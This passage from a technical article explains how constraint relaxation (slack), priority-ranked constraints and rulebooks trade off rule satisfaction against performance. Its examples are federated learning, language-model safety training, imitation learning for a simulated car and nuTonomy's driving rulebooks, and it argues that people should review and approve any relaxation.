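For β = 1, the slack is 2 and the loss falls from 8 to 2. For β = 3, the slack is 1 and the loss falls to 4.5. At the balance point, the rate at which extra slack lowers the loss equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which many training methods already compute. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses the fact that, with this quadratic penalty, the slack equals the multiplier divided by β. For β = 3, the multiplier is 3, so the slack is 1.

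The slack in this example never reaches zero, however large β is, because the first tiny amount of slack adds almost nothing to the objective. This happens even though a constant function satisfies the original rule exactly. A linear cost γu instead gives a slack of 4 − γ when γ is below 4, and zero otherwise. Hounie and colleagues show that a linear cost amounts to training with a fixed penalty, unless the constraints are satisfied with room to spare.

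They tested the method on federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. The requirement was that no client's loss should exceed the average by more than a small amount. Some classes were rarer than others, and clients with many examples of the rare classes found this hard to meet. The resilient version gave those clients more slack. To compare it with the strict version, Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank:

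| Data set and imbalance ratio | Ranks that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 77% | 1.5 points | 10.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 79% | 2.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 92% | 4.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 94% | 2.6 points | 19.4 points |

Most ranks gained a little accuracy and a few lost a lot. Hounie and colleagues intended this, because they regard the clients that lose as outliers. But the requirement existed to protect clients whose results lagged, and the method relaxed it most for them. If the clients were hospitals and the rare class were a rare disease, the gain in average accuracy might not justify the losses at a few hospitals.

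Their other experiment is more favourable. They required networks to keep their loss low on rotated, shifted and scaled copies of handwritten digits, although each data set had only one of these variations. The method gave little slack to the requirement that suited the data and more to the others. On all five data sets, test accuracy was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than with strict constraints. The original specification was partly mistaken here, and the slack helped to correct it.

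*Every Sample Counts* gives each training example its own slack. In one experiment, it trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while staying close to a helpful reference model. When the refusal requirement only had to hold on average, the worst 5 percent of test examples violated it by a mean of 0.31. Imposing the requirement on each example reduced that mean to 0.09.

Slack then undid much of the improvement in safety. With strict requirements on each example, a classifier judged 96 percent of the responses to a set of safety test prompts harmless. That share fell to 77 percent with some slack and 60 percent with more, though the model stayed closer to the helpful reference. Lowering the penalty on slack led to more harmful answers because the relaxed requirement in this case was the safety rule itself.

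### Satisfying the important rules first

Ranking constraints by priority keeps the most important ones from being relaxed. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, some of which may break the rules. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) divides the constraints on the learned policy into an important group B and a less important group A.

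The method builds on the augmented Lagrangian method, which works in rounds. Each round trains the policy to minimise its loss plus a penalty for violations, then adds the remaining violations, multiplied by the penalty weight, to a running total for each constraint. These totals increase the penalty for persistent violations in the next round. If the constraints contradict each other, the totals keep growing, but under suitable convexity assumptions the policy still approaches the best policy for a corrected problem, in which the constraints have moved by the smallest amount that makes them satisfiable.

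With one penalty weight for all constraints, the important ones move too. Andrews and colleagues use two sequences of weights, γ_A for group A and γ_B for group B, and let the ratio γ_A/γ_B shrink to zero. They prove that the policy then approaches a solution with three levels:

1. Group B holds exactly.
2. Among the policies that satisfy B, the violation of A is as small as possible.
3. Among those, the policy imitates the expert as well as possible.

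The lender's two bounds show why the ratio matters. Put the cap of 0.60 in group B and the floor of 0.65 in group A. In each round, the policy is drawn towards the score that minimises

γ_A(0.65 − score)² + γ_B(score − 0.60)²,

which exceeds the cap by 0.05 · γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). In their experiment, Andrews and colleagues keep γ_B at 15 and lower γ_A from 5 to 1/3 over 15 rounds. With those weights, the excess would fall from 0.0125 to about 0.001. It reaches zero only in the limit, so after any finite number of rounds someone still has to check that the important rule holds.

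The theorem assumes that the loss and the constraints are convex in the policy, that group B can be satisfied by itself, and that each round's training error shrinks fast enough. It also requires a technical condition that keeps the policy from diverging to infinity. Neural networks do not meet the convexity assumption, because averaging the outputs of two networks may give a function that no network of the same size can compute. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work for a neural network but does not guarantee that it will.

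Andrews and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that drives around a track where a pedestrian may suddenly step onto a crosswalk. Group A limits total acceleration, including braking, to 2.5. Group B requires the car to brake hard enough to stop in time, which at speed v and free distance d means a deceleration of at least v²/(2d). At a speed of 1.8 and a distance of 0.5, that is 3.24, so the car cannot obey both rules. The expert brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3 and sometimes hits the pedestrian. The networks learned from 1,000 of its drives, and each then drove 2,000 test runs:

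| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Network with the pedestrian rule first | 0% |
| Network with both rules weighted equally | 14% |
| Network with the acceleration limit only | 31% |

The network with only the acceleration limit could not brake hard enough, so it did worse than the expert it copied. Equal weights produced a compromise that broke both rules, though less than the expert did. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the true collision rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.15 percent. Comparison with a network that had only the pedestrian rule could have shown how much the second level reduces hard braking.

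### Ranked rules for driving

Priorities can also apply while a vehicle is driving. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly a possible course of events violates it, and a rulebook ranks the rules. One course is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The planner picks the best course available even if every option is bad, so no situation counts as infeasible.

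If an obstacle blocks the lane and the car cannot stop in time, the rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses. If crossing would cause a crash with an oncoming vehicle, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would not. That order reflects liability, and a ranking by expected injury could lead to a different choice.

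How a rule scores violations matters as much as how the rules are ranked. If a speed limit of 45 km/h scores 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score at 50 km/h as at 90. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring violations by how long the car speeds, or by that time multiplied by the excess speed.

Under a strict ranking, no improvement on a lower rule can justify violating a higher one, which a weighted sum cannot guarantee. But even a trivial improvement on a higher rule outweighs everything below it. If distance from obstacles outranked lane keeping and more distance were always better, a car would cross the line to gain a millimetre. The paper's rulebook avoids this by counting only distances below a threshold, so all sufficiently safe courses tie on that rule and the lower rules determine the choice among them.

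Adding a rule can upset the existing order, and if the new rule is near the top, everything beneath it needs to be reviewed again. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every existing strict preference in the rulebook: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging two rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others.

### When relaxing hides a hazard

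If a car's acceleration limit exists for the passengers' comfort, it is sensible to let the car exceed it to save a pedestrian. If the limit exists because the tyres would lose their grip, relaxing it permits braking that the car cannot perform, and the pedestrian is no safer. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraints that a task imposes, such as avoiding collisions, from those that designers write to make the problem solvable. Designers may change only their own constraints, which must never be weaker than the task's.

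Yang and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with an emergency-braking controller that plans only five steps ahead. It finds acceptable plans at first, then reaches a state from which it can no longer stop in time. Planning over a short horizon makes the problem easier to solve but doesn't remove the obstacle. Engineers therefore need to know why a rule exists before relaxing it. If two real limits conflict, they need to change the system, for example by lowering the speed near crosswalks.

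Relaxation can also weaken rules that the network could have obeyed. Chamon, Amice and colleagues developed the idea of balancing slack against performance for control systems in *Resilient Control* (2020). They acknowledge that their method may violate requirements even under mild disturbances that do not make this necessary, and that strict robustness may be the only sensible choice for critical requirements. The quadratic cost above has the same weakness, since it always gave some slack to a rule that a constant function satisfies. Under the theorem's assumptions, Andrews and colleagues' method avoids this by solving the original problem if all the constraints are compatible. Another safeguard is to compute the smallest slack that makes the rules satisfiable, fix it, and then train for performance.

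With a penalty in the training loss, the trade-off may go unrecorded. An engineer who sets a penalty weight of 15 has not decided how large a violation is acceptable, and a reviewer can't tell from the weight. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) favors constraints because they state the requirement in its own units. Slack states the relaxation in those units too, so if the record shows that the cap moved from 0.60 to 0.625, a reviewer can accept or reject the change.

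However, training measures slack only on the training data, and violations elsewhere may be larger. A verifier therefore has to check the relaxed property as a new specification, which requires an explicit bound. The method used for the simulated car makes excess acceleration small but sets no bound on it. If the car's speed never exceeds 1.9 and pedestrians never appear at a free distance below 0.5, the car never needs to brake harder than 1.9²/(2 · 0.5) = 3.61. The engineer could then replace the limit of 2.5 with two limits, 2.5 when no pedestrian is visible and 3.61 when one is, and have a verifier check both along with the pedestrian rule.

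Andrews and colleagues cap the amount of braking the pedestrian rule can require, so a network could satisfy the rule and still not stop in time for a pedestrian who appears late enough. "Satisfies the pedestrian-safety constraint" would then not be true of the rule most readers would imagine. Robustness results can be misread in the same way. "Robust on 90.8 percent of images" might mean a guaranteed set of up to three classes, and "robust on 90.6 percent" might allow a tenth of all nearby inputs to receive another class. A report can prevent this by giving the relaxed property its own name and stating the bound, the tolerance or the excluded inputs next to the result.

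People also need to approve the relaxation before the system is used, because choosing which rule to relax means judging whom to protect. Censi and colleagues suggest that priorities for driving should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate. For a single product, approval means more if reviewers see concrete cases as well as averages. In the federated learning experiment, a reviewer who saw only that 92 percent of ranks had improved might approve the change. Seeing the loss of 23.3 points as well might lead the reviewer to ask which client it affected.
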